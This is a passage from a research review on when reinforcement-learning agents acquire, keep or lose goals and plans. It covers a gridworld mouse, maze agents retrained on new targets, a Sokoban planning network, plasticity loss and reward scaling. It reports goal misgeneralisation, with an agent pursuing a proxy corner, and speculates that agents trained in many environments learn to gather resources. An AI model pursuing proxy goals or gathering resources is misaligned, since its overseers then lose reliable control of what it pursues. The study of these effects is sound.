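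### How long the drift lasts

Elliott and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the number of updates before a network switched from drifting to corner-seeking:

updates ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

Its predictions were within 9.1% of the observed times. At α = 0.4, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 lengthens the drift from about 600 updates to about 1,600, as expected from the free energy formula, because delay then reduces the discounted reward less.

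The effect of α is harder to explain. Placing the cheese at random more often slightly increases the benefit of leaving the drift, from about 0.12 to 0.15 at γ = 0.98 as α rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The Bayesian learner should therefore switch sooner, but the networks switched about 200 updates later.

The free energy formula also fails to predict how long the switch takes. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the networks drifted for about 990 updates, or 9.5 million episodes. With the regret gap of 0.14, the formula gives a critical sample size of only about 6,000 episodes, fewer than the network saw in a single update. Elliott and colleagues expect the learner's n to be related to the number of episodes in training, but do not specify how. Their theory supports predictions about whether complexity rises at a switch, and to some extent about which stages appear, but not about how long training must last.

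### From the Bayesian learner to gradient descent

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the connection between the Bayesian theory and gradient descent as an open problem. One difficulty is that a plateau in training may be a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The local learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum, where no nearby weights have lower loss. A mouse that eventually leaves the drift must have found a direction in which the loss falls, so the drift may be a saddle rather than a minimum.

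*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) analyses simpler networks that learn a set of patterns one after another. The randomness of gradient descent changes how long each stage takes, but the networks still learn the strongest patterns first. This makes an orderly sequence of stages plausible but does not show that free energy determines it.

Experiments in supervised learning also give practical support for applying the theory to gradient descent. *Patterning* (2026) uses the theory to choose which training examples to emphasise, and explicitly assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. The method made an induction circuit form sooner or later in a small language model, and selected which of two algorithms a network learned in a bracket-balancing task. These interventions might not have worked if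 the theory had no bearing on gradient descent, but nobody has reported a similar test in the gridworld.

Lau and colleagues found that the estimated λ of an image classifier was lower when they trained it at higher learning rates or with smaller batches. In most of these runs the training loss had reached zero, so the networks differed in complexity while fitting the training data equally well. A higher learning rate might therefore keep a mouse in its simple habit for longer, or it might speed up every stage. Elliott and colleagues trained at only one rate, so their results do not show which happens.

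### Complexity falls while behaviour stays the same

After the mouse had learned to go straight to the cheese, its policy hardly changed, but the estimated λ gradually fell in every run. Elliott and colleagues think gradient descent was moving towards simpler ways of representing the same policy. The overall size of the weights kept growing throughout training, so shrinking weights cannot explain the fall in λ, though they might in modular addition.

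*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes a process that could produce such a fall. It studies how gradient descent with added random noise moves among equally good solutions. The noise pulls the weights towards solutions where they have more freedom to vary, and the pull becomes very strong near them. Ordinary training has a different kind of noise, so the result is only suggestive.

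The coefficient can also change in episodes where the mouse's behaviour doesn't show a switch. Elliott and colleagues measured λ again using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where corner-seeking and cheese-seeking both earn the maximum return. The estimate often jumped or changed direction when the mouse switched to cheese-seeking in the other episodes. A measurement like this might one day be used to detect a change of goal when both goals lead to the same actions. It is too noisy to rely on for now, because the estimates varied much more within and between networks than those from the full mix of episodes.

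### What stopping early would leave

In a run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, stopping after about 2,000 of the 8,138 updates would have left a mouse that seeks the corner. It reaches the corner by a shortest route from every square, so it would look perfect if its designer tested it only with the cheese there. When the cheese is to its right or below it, the mouse walks away from the cheese, which is goal misgeneralisation caused in this case by too little training.

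More variety in the cheese's position might not have prevented the corner-seeking. In 60% of the episodes the cheese could already be anywhere, and in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the game 10% was enough by the end of training. Stopping at the corner-seeking stage means accepting a shortfall of 0.37 in average return, and many unintended policies fall within that tolerance.

Elliott and colleagues propose that a partly trained agent may follow a different rule from the finished agent, and that this rule stays in place because it is simpler. The usual view is that the partly trained agent is a rough version of the finished one, and that more training refines what is already there. They also make two suggestions that their experiment does not test. Reward models might score long answers higher because that rule is simpler, and an agent trained in many environments might learn to gather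 resources in all of them because one general rule is simpler than many specific ones.

### Whether the mouse has a goal

Even the corner-seeking mouse may not have the corner as a goal. The grid has no inner walls and the corner never moves, so "go to the corner" and "never go right or down" lead to the same behaviour. Drifting up and left reaches the corner from every starting square, even though it ignores what the mouse sees.

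Cheese-seeking is a stronger candidate, because the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves. But in an open grid the mouse only needs to compare two positions, not plan a route. Each of the 14,520 arrangements also came up thousands of times in training, so the experiment does not show what the mouse would do in an unfamiliar one. Elliott and colleagues propose extending the work to mazes, where researchers could train on some layouts and test on others.

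Corner-seeking, the proxy, is the behaviour most clearly confined to a middle range of training in these results. It appears as training continues and then gives way to cheese-seeking. This pattern also depends on α. If the cheese is always in the corner, the mouse never learns to look for it elsewhere, and if the cheese is always placed at random, nothing favours the corner. Once learned, cheese-seeking lasted until training stopped, so if longer training erodes it, that happens after 8,138 updates.

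## Maze agents trained on two goals in turn: whether the first goal survives

Brown and Young changed their maze agents' target halfway through training, whereas Elliott and colleagues rewarded their mouse for the same thing throughout. In later tests, Brown and Young's agents generally kept pursuing features of the first target, although the second stage of training did not reward those features.

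### The mazes and the two stages

Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent's input is an image of the maze. The target has one of three colours (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring), which gives 12 possible targets. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the target, which ends the episode, and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it. Episodes also end after 200 steps.

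Brown and Young trained one agent on each target for 3 million steps with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black targets, for a total of 108 agents. They trained 190 more with a distractor, a second object that gave no reward.

The 108 agents had seen only one object at a time in training, so they had never had to choose between two. In the two-object test mazes, each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes.

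### From choices to scores

To turn choices into scores, Brown and Young used the Elo system, best known for rating chess players. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Suppose an agent reaches a red cross before a red ring in 76 of 100 mazes, and the red ring before a blue ring in 76 of 100. Each result implies a gap of 200 points, so the red cross should be 400 points above the blue ring. The formula then predicts that the agent will reach the cross first in 91 of 100 mazes. If the agent instead reaches the blue ring first in most of them, its choices form a cycle and no set of scores can fit them.

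Some episodes end before the agent reaches either object, so Brown and Young also score reaching nothing, and they set that score to zero. A negative score for an object means the agent misses it more often than it reaches it.

These scores were 89.73% accurate on held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that training had not required.

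However, this coherence may have a simple source. Brown and Young also fitted scores in which each object's score is the sum of one number for its colour and one for its shape. These scores improved on random guessing by about 88% as much as separate scores for all 24 objects did. A network that responds separately to redness and to crosses will rank most objects consistently without representing a ranking anywhere.

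### What the second stage leaves in place

Brown and Young measured the value of a feature, such as blue, by averaging an agent's scores over all the objects that have it. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which is also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses much more than for red objects, while one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red objects.

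An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. The same pattern held across all the two-stage agents. Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first target. Agents ended up valuing that feature much more if their first target had included it, whether or not their two targets shared another feature.

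The result was different when the two goals shared a feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than if it had met red only in the second stage, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. This resembles an effect in animals that psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. An agent that already heads for red things does well in mazes with a red cross, so training does little to make it learn about the shape. In some of these runs, reward did not dip when the target changed.

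When agents train on one target at a time, the order can affect what they value. If the two targets shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less when the cross came second. Reversing the order had no strong effect when the targets shared no features.

### A model with ten hidden numbers

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten hidden numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. The value of an object is

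v = φ · Sw

where φ is a list that marks the object's colour and shape, and S is a table that converts the hidden numbers into values for each feature. When the target is the only object in the maze, the model predicts that the agent reaches it with probability p = σ(v), where σ again turns a number into a probability.

A training stage then adjusts w in small steps to increase

p + τh(p)

The first term is the reward. The second, h(p), is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when success and failure are equally likely. τ sets how much the entropy counts. The gradient always moves w in the direction Sᵀφ, by an amount proportional to 1 − τv, so w stops moving when v reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is about 0.70, so each stage raises the target's value to about 1.43, which corresponds to a success rate of 81%. The next stage starts from the final w of the previous one.

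Similarity between features determines how far the change spreads. If a stage raises the target's value by some amount, the value of another object changes by that amount times

(φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ)

where φ′ describes the other object. In the fitted table, training on diamonds also raises the value of circles, while training on crosses lowers that of rings.

A simplified calculation reproduces all the main findings. It assumes that every value starts at zero and that nothing spreads between different features. Each stage then divides the remaining distance to 1.43 between the target's two features in proportion to their strengths. In the fitted model, these strengths are about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for cross and 3.5 for diamond. Training on a red diamond gives red 0.81 and diamond 0.63. A red cross is then already worth 0.81, so a second stage on it adds only the remaining 0.63, of which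 0.21 goes to red and 0.42 to cross.

| Feature | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.48 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Cross | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In the middle column, diamond keeps its value through the second stage, red grows stronger, and cross ends with less than half the value it would have had without the first stage. The last column shows the effect of reversing the order.

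### How well the model predicts new training sequences

The full model has 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young tested it on training sequences left out of the fitting and compared it with simpler versions. The errors below measure the distance between predicted and observed choices, where zero is a perfect match.

| Model | Error on a held-out quarter of sequences | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
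|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Both targets trained at once | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No spread between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Last target only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The right-hand column is the harder test, because the model had to predict the effects of a second stage without any data from one. Of the simpler versions, the one that ignores the first target is the least accurate, which is further evidence that first-stage goals persist. The version that ignores the order of the targets is only slightly less accurate than the full model, so order effects are real but account for a small part of the differences between agents.

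### A first goal with nothing against it

In the model, the first goal survives because second-stage training never penalizes it. If the second-stage mazes contain only red crosses, a tendency to chase blue diamonds doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If a distractor is added, the model's update also lowers the value of the distractor's features, and by more when the agent is more likely to go for it.

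Putting the old target into the second-stage mazes as a distractor should therefore weaken the first goal, much as mazes with the cheese away from the corner prevented corner-seeking. Brown and Young report persistence only for agents trained without distractors, so their results show that a goal can survive later training in which its target is absent, but not how well it would survive training that penalises pursuing it.

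### When a network can no longer learn

An old goal might also survive because the network has trained for so long that it can't learn a new one. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it has already learned.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They updated an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot 100,000 times on its first 100 data points, then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new data points. They also trained a newly initialised network on data collected by an agent that had failed with nine updates per step. The new network learned quickly, so the data were adequate and the problem was in the old network. Periodically reinitialising the network while keeping its data helped most when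 the number of updates per step was high.

Long training can have a similar effect without such a start. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, the algorithm that Brown and Young used. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, the ant did worse after each change. With constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become inactive, and its weights had kept growing. Penalising large weights reduced the damage, and also continually reinitialising little-used units worked better.

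The constant-friction result counts against the idea that loss of plasticity preserves old goals. The ant's task never changed, yet the ant lost its learned ability to walk. A network that no longer learns well may also lose its old behaviour.

### Too little exploration

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some apparent loss of plasticity comes from a lack of exploration. PPO usually picks a robot's movements at random from a bell curve around the preferred movement, and training also adjusts the curve's width, σ. When Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues repeated the ant experiment with changing friction, σ shrank as rewards collapsed. They then made standard PPO follow the σ of a successful run that had a penalty on large weights, and it did about as well as that run.

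A small σ also makes a fixed learning rate more likely to destabilize training. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the curvature of the loss grows at least as fast as 1/σ². If σ falls to a tenth, the curvature grows about a hundredfold, and steps that used to be safe may overshoot. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to σ² prevented the collapse but didn't restore the ant's ability to adapt. Its reward stayed only slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the successful methods.

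They also trained a simulated robot arm for 5,000 rounds and then locked one of its joints. Resetting σ to its starting value let the policy solve the changed task within 100 rounds, much sooner than policies that kept their small σ. The network could still learn once it tried a wider range of movements.

Exploration is unlikely to explain every case. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) measured plasticity directly, as the share of the error on a new artificial task that a network removes in a fixed number of steps. In its simulated robots, plasticity fell most early in training. Plasticity loss also occurs in language models, which take no actions while they learn to predict text. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) trained models on eight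 languages in rotation and regularly tested how fast a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. Models with 5 million weights, not counting those that encode vocabulary, learned it more slowly after the first rotation, and those with 83 million only after the seventh.

### Which explanation fits the maze agents

The maze agents show little sign of being unable to learn. When Brown and Young changed the target, reward often fell but recovered quickly. They describe persistence and blocking as consistent with loss of plasticity, but their model produces both effects in a learner whose ability to learn never declines.

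Transferring the first-stage policy to a new network before the second stage could separate the explanations. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restores plasticity this way, by training a newly initialised, partly frozen network to imitate the old policy. If crosses were still blocked after such a transfer, lost plasticity in the original weights could not be the reason.

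*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that language models took on topics such as immigration. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, largely set these stances. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers rarely changed them, because the two answers usually expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers used pairs that clearly differed in values, the stances could shift. The pairs with similar values resemble the maze agents' second stage of training, which contained nothing that opposed the first goal.

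In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained 11 copies of a language model on survey answers with different mixes of Democratic and Republican opinion. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a mix with 40 to 60% of either side could bring every copy back to an even balance. For some copies, no mix restored the balance when the second round used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO provides little training signal when nearly all the sampled answers are the same. An old preference may therefore last because the model rarely produces the alternative that training would reward.

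### Settings that stayed fixed

Brown and Young used the same learning rate (0.0001), the same rewards and the same 3 million steps in every stage. They trained each agent with one random seed and used at most two stages. The experiment therefore does not test the band hypothesis for any of these settings.

In their model, multiplying the reward by R moves the point at which a stage stops from 1/τ to R/τ. In the simplified calculation, doubling the reward in the red diamond stage alone would raise the value of red to 1.61. A red cross would then be worth more than 1.43, the point at which the second stage stops, so the agent would learn no preference for crosses. Whether real networks behave this way depends on how the training algorithm rescales rewards.

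The model predicts that a longer first stage strengthens the first goal only until the target's value reaches 1/τ, and that a longer second stage cannot remove a goal it never penalises. However, Brown and Young suggest that training for far longer might make earlier goals matter less. Extending the second stage well beyond 3 million steps, with several seeds, would show whether the first goal fades.

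## A Sokoban agent: when internal plans appear during training

Brown and Young's tests show which objects an agent prefers, but not whether it plans a route before it moves. The best evidence that training alone can produce such plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The character cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target.

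### Why short-sighted moves fail

In the version that Bush and colleagues used, the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Taking an immediate reward can prevent the agent from finishing. Suppose one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point at once but seals the corridor, so the agent does better to push it aside, even though that earns nothing yet. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in training, the 10 points for finishing are still worth about 4 when they are thirty steps away.

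The agent receives no planning algorithm and no model of the game. Its network uses a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and it carries the stored numbers over to the next move. Bush and colleagues trained it for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels. It then solved 97.3% of new levels.

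### Reading a plan from the network

For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was one of the four directions or "never". A probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. The table gives each probe's F1 score, which combines how often an answer is correct with the share of true cases it finds, averaged over the five possible answers. A perfect score is 1.

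| What the probe predicts | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Contents of the square only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's steps | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Box pushes | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

Probes of the board reached only 0.46 and 0.52 even when they were also given the eight neighbouring squares. The network therefore contains information about its future behaviour that is not easy to decode from the board. In the Craftax agent, by contrast, the screen was as informative as the internal activity. The Sokoban network's information is organised as a map of routes. When Bush and colleagues tried to decode a list of moves instead, such as the action five steps ahead, their probes did only slightly better than probes of the board.

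The researchers also followed the decoded routes while the network was still computing. The routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, until they met. In one level, the early plan sent a box down a corridor where it would have cut the agent off from another box, and the network soon replaced that plan with a longer route. The plan also changed when the researchers put a new wall across it. But when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes kept the old route. These are selected examples from hand-made levels, so they do not show how often the network corrects a bad plan.

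A more systematic test used the corridor trap, with 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to five steps at the start, which gave the network extra time to compute. With corridors of length 2, the agent solved at least half the levels without any extra steps, but with corridors of length 14 it needed three to do so. In the long corridors, the decoded route grew backward from the far end, and the planned first move changed when the route reached the entrance. We would expect this from a search that advances a few squares at a time.

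### Changing the plan and finding its parts

Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's own path by adding patterns to the network's activity, and they used the same method on boxes that could reach their target by a short or a long route. The agent solved the level by the long route in 56%, 73% or 81% of attempts when they altered the first, second or third layer, respectively. With random patterns, it did so in 32%, 31% and 4%. Without thinking time, the agent failed all 200 levels in another set of corridor traps, but it solved some of them when the researchers used a similar intervention to insert the missing part of the plan.

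Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to individual components of a network with the same design. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store planned routes. If a channel for pushing right is active at one square, learned weights activate it at the next square to the right, so the route grows. Other weights extend routes backward from targets, and weaker ones add turns. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last steps so that an alternative can replace it. The weights thus encode where each push leads, a part of the game's rules that nobody supplied.

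Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it in 37 of them, chosen at random, lowered the share by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that do not store routes. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Four networks trained from other random seeds also had route-extending weights.

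In ordinary levels, using probes to alter the plan for the agent's steps changed its next action as intended only 20.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the plan for boxes. This seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' success in redirecting the agent's path. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the plan for the agent's steps matters only while the agent is not pushing a box. Bush and colleagues had designed their levels so that the agent first had to walk to the boxes.

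### When the plans become readable

To find out when the plans appeared, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and trained new probes on each one. Most of the improvement in probe scores came early in this period. After 50 million steps, a fifth of the full training, the scores were only somewhat below their final values.

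They also gave each checkpoint five thinking steps on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels and counted how many more it solved. The steps reliably helped only once the probes could decode the agent's plans well. The checkpoints that benefited were also those whose plans became more accurate during the steps, which suggests that the steps helped by improving the plans.

This timing is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve in the first 50 million steps and any two will tend to rise together. Also, the probe scores measure how well a probe predicts what the agent will do, and an agent that still moves erratically is hard to predict whether or not it has plans. Bush and colleagues intervened only on fully trained agents. Repeating the interventions on the early checkpoints would show when the plans began to control behaviour.

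### Eight times as much training

In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained the same type of network for about 2 billion steps. Its performance without thinking time improved throughout the run, especially on medium levels.

| Training steps | Ordinary new levels solved | Medium levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% |
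| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% |

The benefit of thinking time, by contrast, was already large after 70 million steps and grew a little more until 200 million. After that it stayed about the same on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones.

The decline on medium levels probably does not mean that the network was losing its plans, although it resembles the upper edge of a band. An agent that fails fewer levels has less to gain from thinking steps. At the end of training, six thinking steps still raised success on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%, removing a fifth of the failures.

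The agent had also learned to give itself time to think. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step lowered its score by 0.1 points in this version of the game. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level, and six forced thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of the early ones. On hard levels, the accuracy of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during circles and by 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Forced thinking steps should therefore help this agent less than one that doesn't pause on its own.

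Extra thinking time mainly prevents hasty moves. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking time, it placed the first three boxes later than it did without that time. *Pacing Outside the Box*, the researchers' summary, calls the network "greedy by default". Thinking time can also hurt performance. With six extra steps, the agent solved 6.87% of medium levels that it had failed before, but failed 2.23% that it had solved.

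The best evidence that the plans lasted comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who took their network from this long run. Erasing its stored routes would not have done so much damage if two billion steps of training had replaced planning with reflexes. Over the range tested, then, planning appears early and remains, so it has a minimum training length but no observed maximum.

### What one training recipe leaves open

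These results concern the length of training, but the learning rate also changed, falling steadily from 0.0004 to zero or nearly zero in both runs. Readable plans and the benefit of thinking time emerged while the rate was still at least four fifths of its starting value. The later stability may be partly due to smaller updates, as in the long transformer runs of Raventós and colleagues. A run at a constant rate could show whether the plans also persist through two billion steps of larger updates.

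The studies provide little evidence about reward size. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained additional agents for 800 million steps with an option to stand still. The penalty for standing still was between 0.05 and 0.1 points, while the penalty for moving was always 0.1. When the penalty for standing still was lower, the agents stood still more and walked in fewer circles, and the total time they spent doing either stayed about the same. This supports the view that the agents walk in circles to gain time. But the experiment changed the penalty for waiting relative to moving, not the scale of all rewards, and it did not measure whether plans form more or less readily.

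Neither study varied the number of training levels. CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels seemed to memorise them, and a Sokoban agent trained on so few might do the same, since it could then solve them without planning. If so, an agent would need enough different levels, as well as enough training, to learn to plan. An experimenter could test this by training agents on 100, 10,000 and 900,000 levels and repeating the interventions on each network.

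Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in three networks with different designs: one with a single layer that runs nine times per move, one with nine layers that run once, and one with 24 blocks and no memory between moves. All three, however, process the board as a grid, which suits a puzzle where each push affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

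### Planning in an open-ended world

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, looked for planning in a more complex setting. They turned Craftax, the survival game in which the agent appeared to have only reflexes, into a foraging world of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only its surroundings, food runs out locally, and predators chase it. The reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half their maximum.

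Agents with a recurrent network first explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food, preferring those where they had eaten less often. Networks without memory did much worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained decoders to estimate the agent's past and future positions from the network's internal state.

This is evidence of memory and of behaviour that resembles planning, but weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. A future position may be decodable only because the agent is already heading there. In some experiments, the researchers trained the network to report its own position, which makes positions easier to decode. Interventions like those in Sokoban could show whether a plan causes the behaviour.

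### A plan is not yet a goal

The Sokoban agent builds a new plan for every level, so no single plan can be a lasting goal. The procedure that connects boxes to targets is a better candidate, because steering boxes towards targets on unfamiliar boards is goal-like. The procedure works in levels with five or six boxes, and Bush and colleagues found that it runs even when they remove the agent from the board and nothing can carry out a plan.

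The procedure's ultimate goal is less clear. In every training level, putting boxes on targets coincides with earning reward, much as reaching the coin coincided with reaching the right-hand end in CoinRun. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues could decode the network's estimate of total reward, but they looked for separate values for rival plans and found none. The network may discard a route because it is blocked or because a stronger one suppresses it, without comparing the rewards of the two.

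Whether the procedure persists under a new objective is also untested. Brown and Young's method would suit this question. Researchers could retrain the agent to push boxes onto a different kind of square, then check whether routes to the old targets still form inside the network and whether the agent follows them when both kinds of square are present.

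## Reward size and reward sparsity: a simulated robot and language models on programming puzzles

None of the Sokoban experiments changed the overall size of the rewards. Scaling all the rewards can act like changing the learning rate or have almost no effect, depending on the training algorithm. In algorithms that also reward randomness, it changes which policy is best. How often an agent earns a reward matters in a different way, because an agent that never performs a behaviour cannot learn it from a reward, however large.

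### From reward size to step size

In REINFORCE, the reward multiplies the gradient, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate η. With weight decay, the match is no longer exact, because the learning rate also multiplies the decay and the reward does not.

Most networks train with Adam, an algorithm that keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. It moves the weight by an amount proportional to

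η × m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling the rewards doubles m and quadruples v, so the ratio of m to √v stays the same. *Unit Scaling* (2023) notes that the cancellation is exact if ε is zero and the factor stays constant throughout training. If the rewards suddenly doubled halfway through a run, the steps would grow for a while, until the running averages caught up.

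GRPO, which trains many reasoning models, removes the size of the reward even earlier. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and in the standard version, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) set out in *SCOPE-RL*, each answer counts in the update according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average)/(standard deviation of the group)

If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. These advantages stay the same if the reward is 10. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves the same invariance for a method that normalises all of an agent's returns in a training round. But if all four answers fail, every reward equals the average, so the group has no effect on the weights, however large the reward for success is.

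### When training also rewards randomness

Some algorithms maximise the reward plus α times the policy's entropy, the same measure of randomness as in Brown and Young's model of the maze agents. The constant α is called the temperature. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is

π(a) proportional to exp(reward of a/α)

Only the ratio of reward to temperature α matters, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving α. Adam cannot cancel this effect because it rescales the whole gradient, which leaves the balance between reward and entropy unchanged.

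Suppose action A earns a reward of 1, action B earns nothing, and α is 1. The best policy then chooses A with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. Without the entropy term, the best policy would always choose A, whatever the size of the reward.

A KL penalty has a similar effect. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The formula for the best policy then multiplies each exponential by the reference probability. The last column of the table assumes a penalty of strength 1 and a reference model that chooses A only 1% of the time.

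| Reward for A | Best probability of A with the entropy term | Best probability of A with the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 99.6% |

In GRPO, the size of the reward has no effect even with such a term, if the algorithm normalises the rewards before adding it. The strength of the term still matters. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight mathematical language model with and without an entropy bonus. Raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 acts like cutting the rewards to a fifth. The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks was 51.6 without a bonus, 51.7 with a bonus of 0.01 and 47.2 with a bonus of 0.05.

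### A band in the Ant robot's performance

The best-known experiment on reward size comes from *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), in which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced an algorithm with an entropy term and trained it to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They fixed the temperature and multiplied all the rewards by a constant, the reward scale.

At small reward scales, the policy stayed almost uniform and the robot barely used the reward. At large scales, the robot learned quickly at first, but its policy soon became nearly deterministic, so it stopped exploring and kept a poor way of moving. With an intermediate scale, it learned faster and reached a higher final return. Haarnoja and colleagues used a scale of 5 for Ant and 20 for one version of a humanoid robot, and they report that reward scale was the only setting they had to tune.

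This is a band in performance, since the experiment measured returns and did not test whether any of the robots steered towards an outcome. The lower edge arises because a nearly random policy is the best one under the combined objective when rewards are small. The upper edge is closer to the intuition behind the band hypothesis, since strong pressure fixes an early habit in place. But the robot with that habit also does badly at its training task, so its failure doesn't show that strong pressure makes goals rarer in capable agents.

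The band of reward scales that work also varies between robots. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that scales between 1 and 10 worked well for Ant and two other standard robots, while a simulation of a real robot called Minitaur needed a scale about a hundred times larger. When they let the algorithm adjust the temperature during training to keep the average entropy near a target, the same range of targets worked for all four robots. In the Minitaur simulation, the extra randomness helped the policy escape a habit of diving forward, which often ended in a fall. The reward scale seems to have mattered in these experiments because it indirectly controlled how long the policy kept trying different movements.

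### Puzzles that a model almost never solves

Ant receives some reward at nearly every step, but a language model that writes programs may receive none for thousands of attempts. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied this case with puzzles based on Manufactoria, a browser game from 2010. In the game, robots carrying strips of coloured tape enter a factory, which the player must design to accept some strips and reject others. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a programming task with new puzzles and an invented syntax, so that the solutions could not have been in any model's earlier training data.

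In the main set of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion weights, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on 742 similar puzzles, using 48 puzzles per step and a group of 16 attempts at each. When only programs that passed every test earned a reward, the model did not improve, because every attempt in each group failed.

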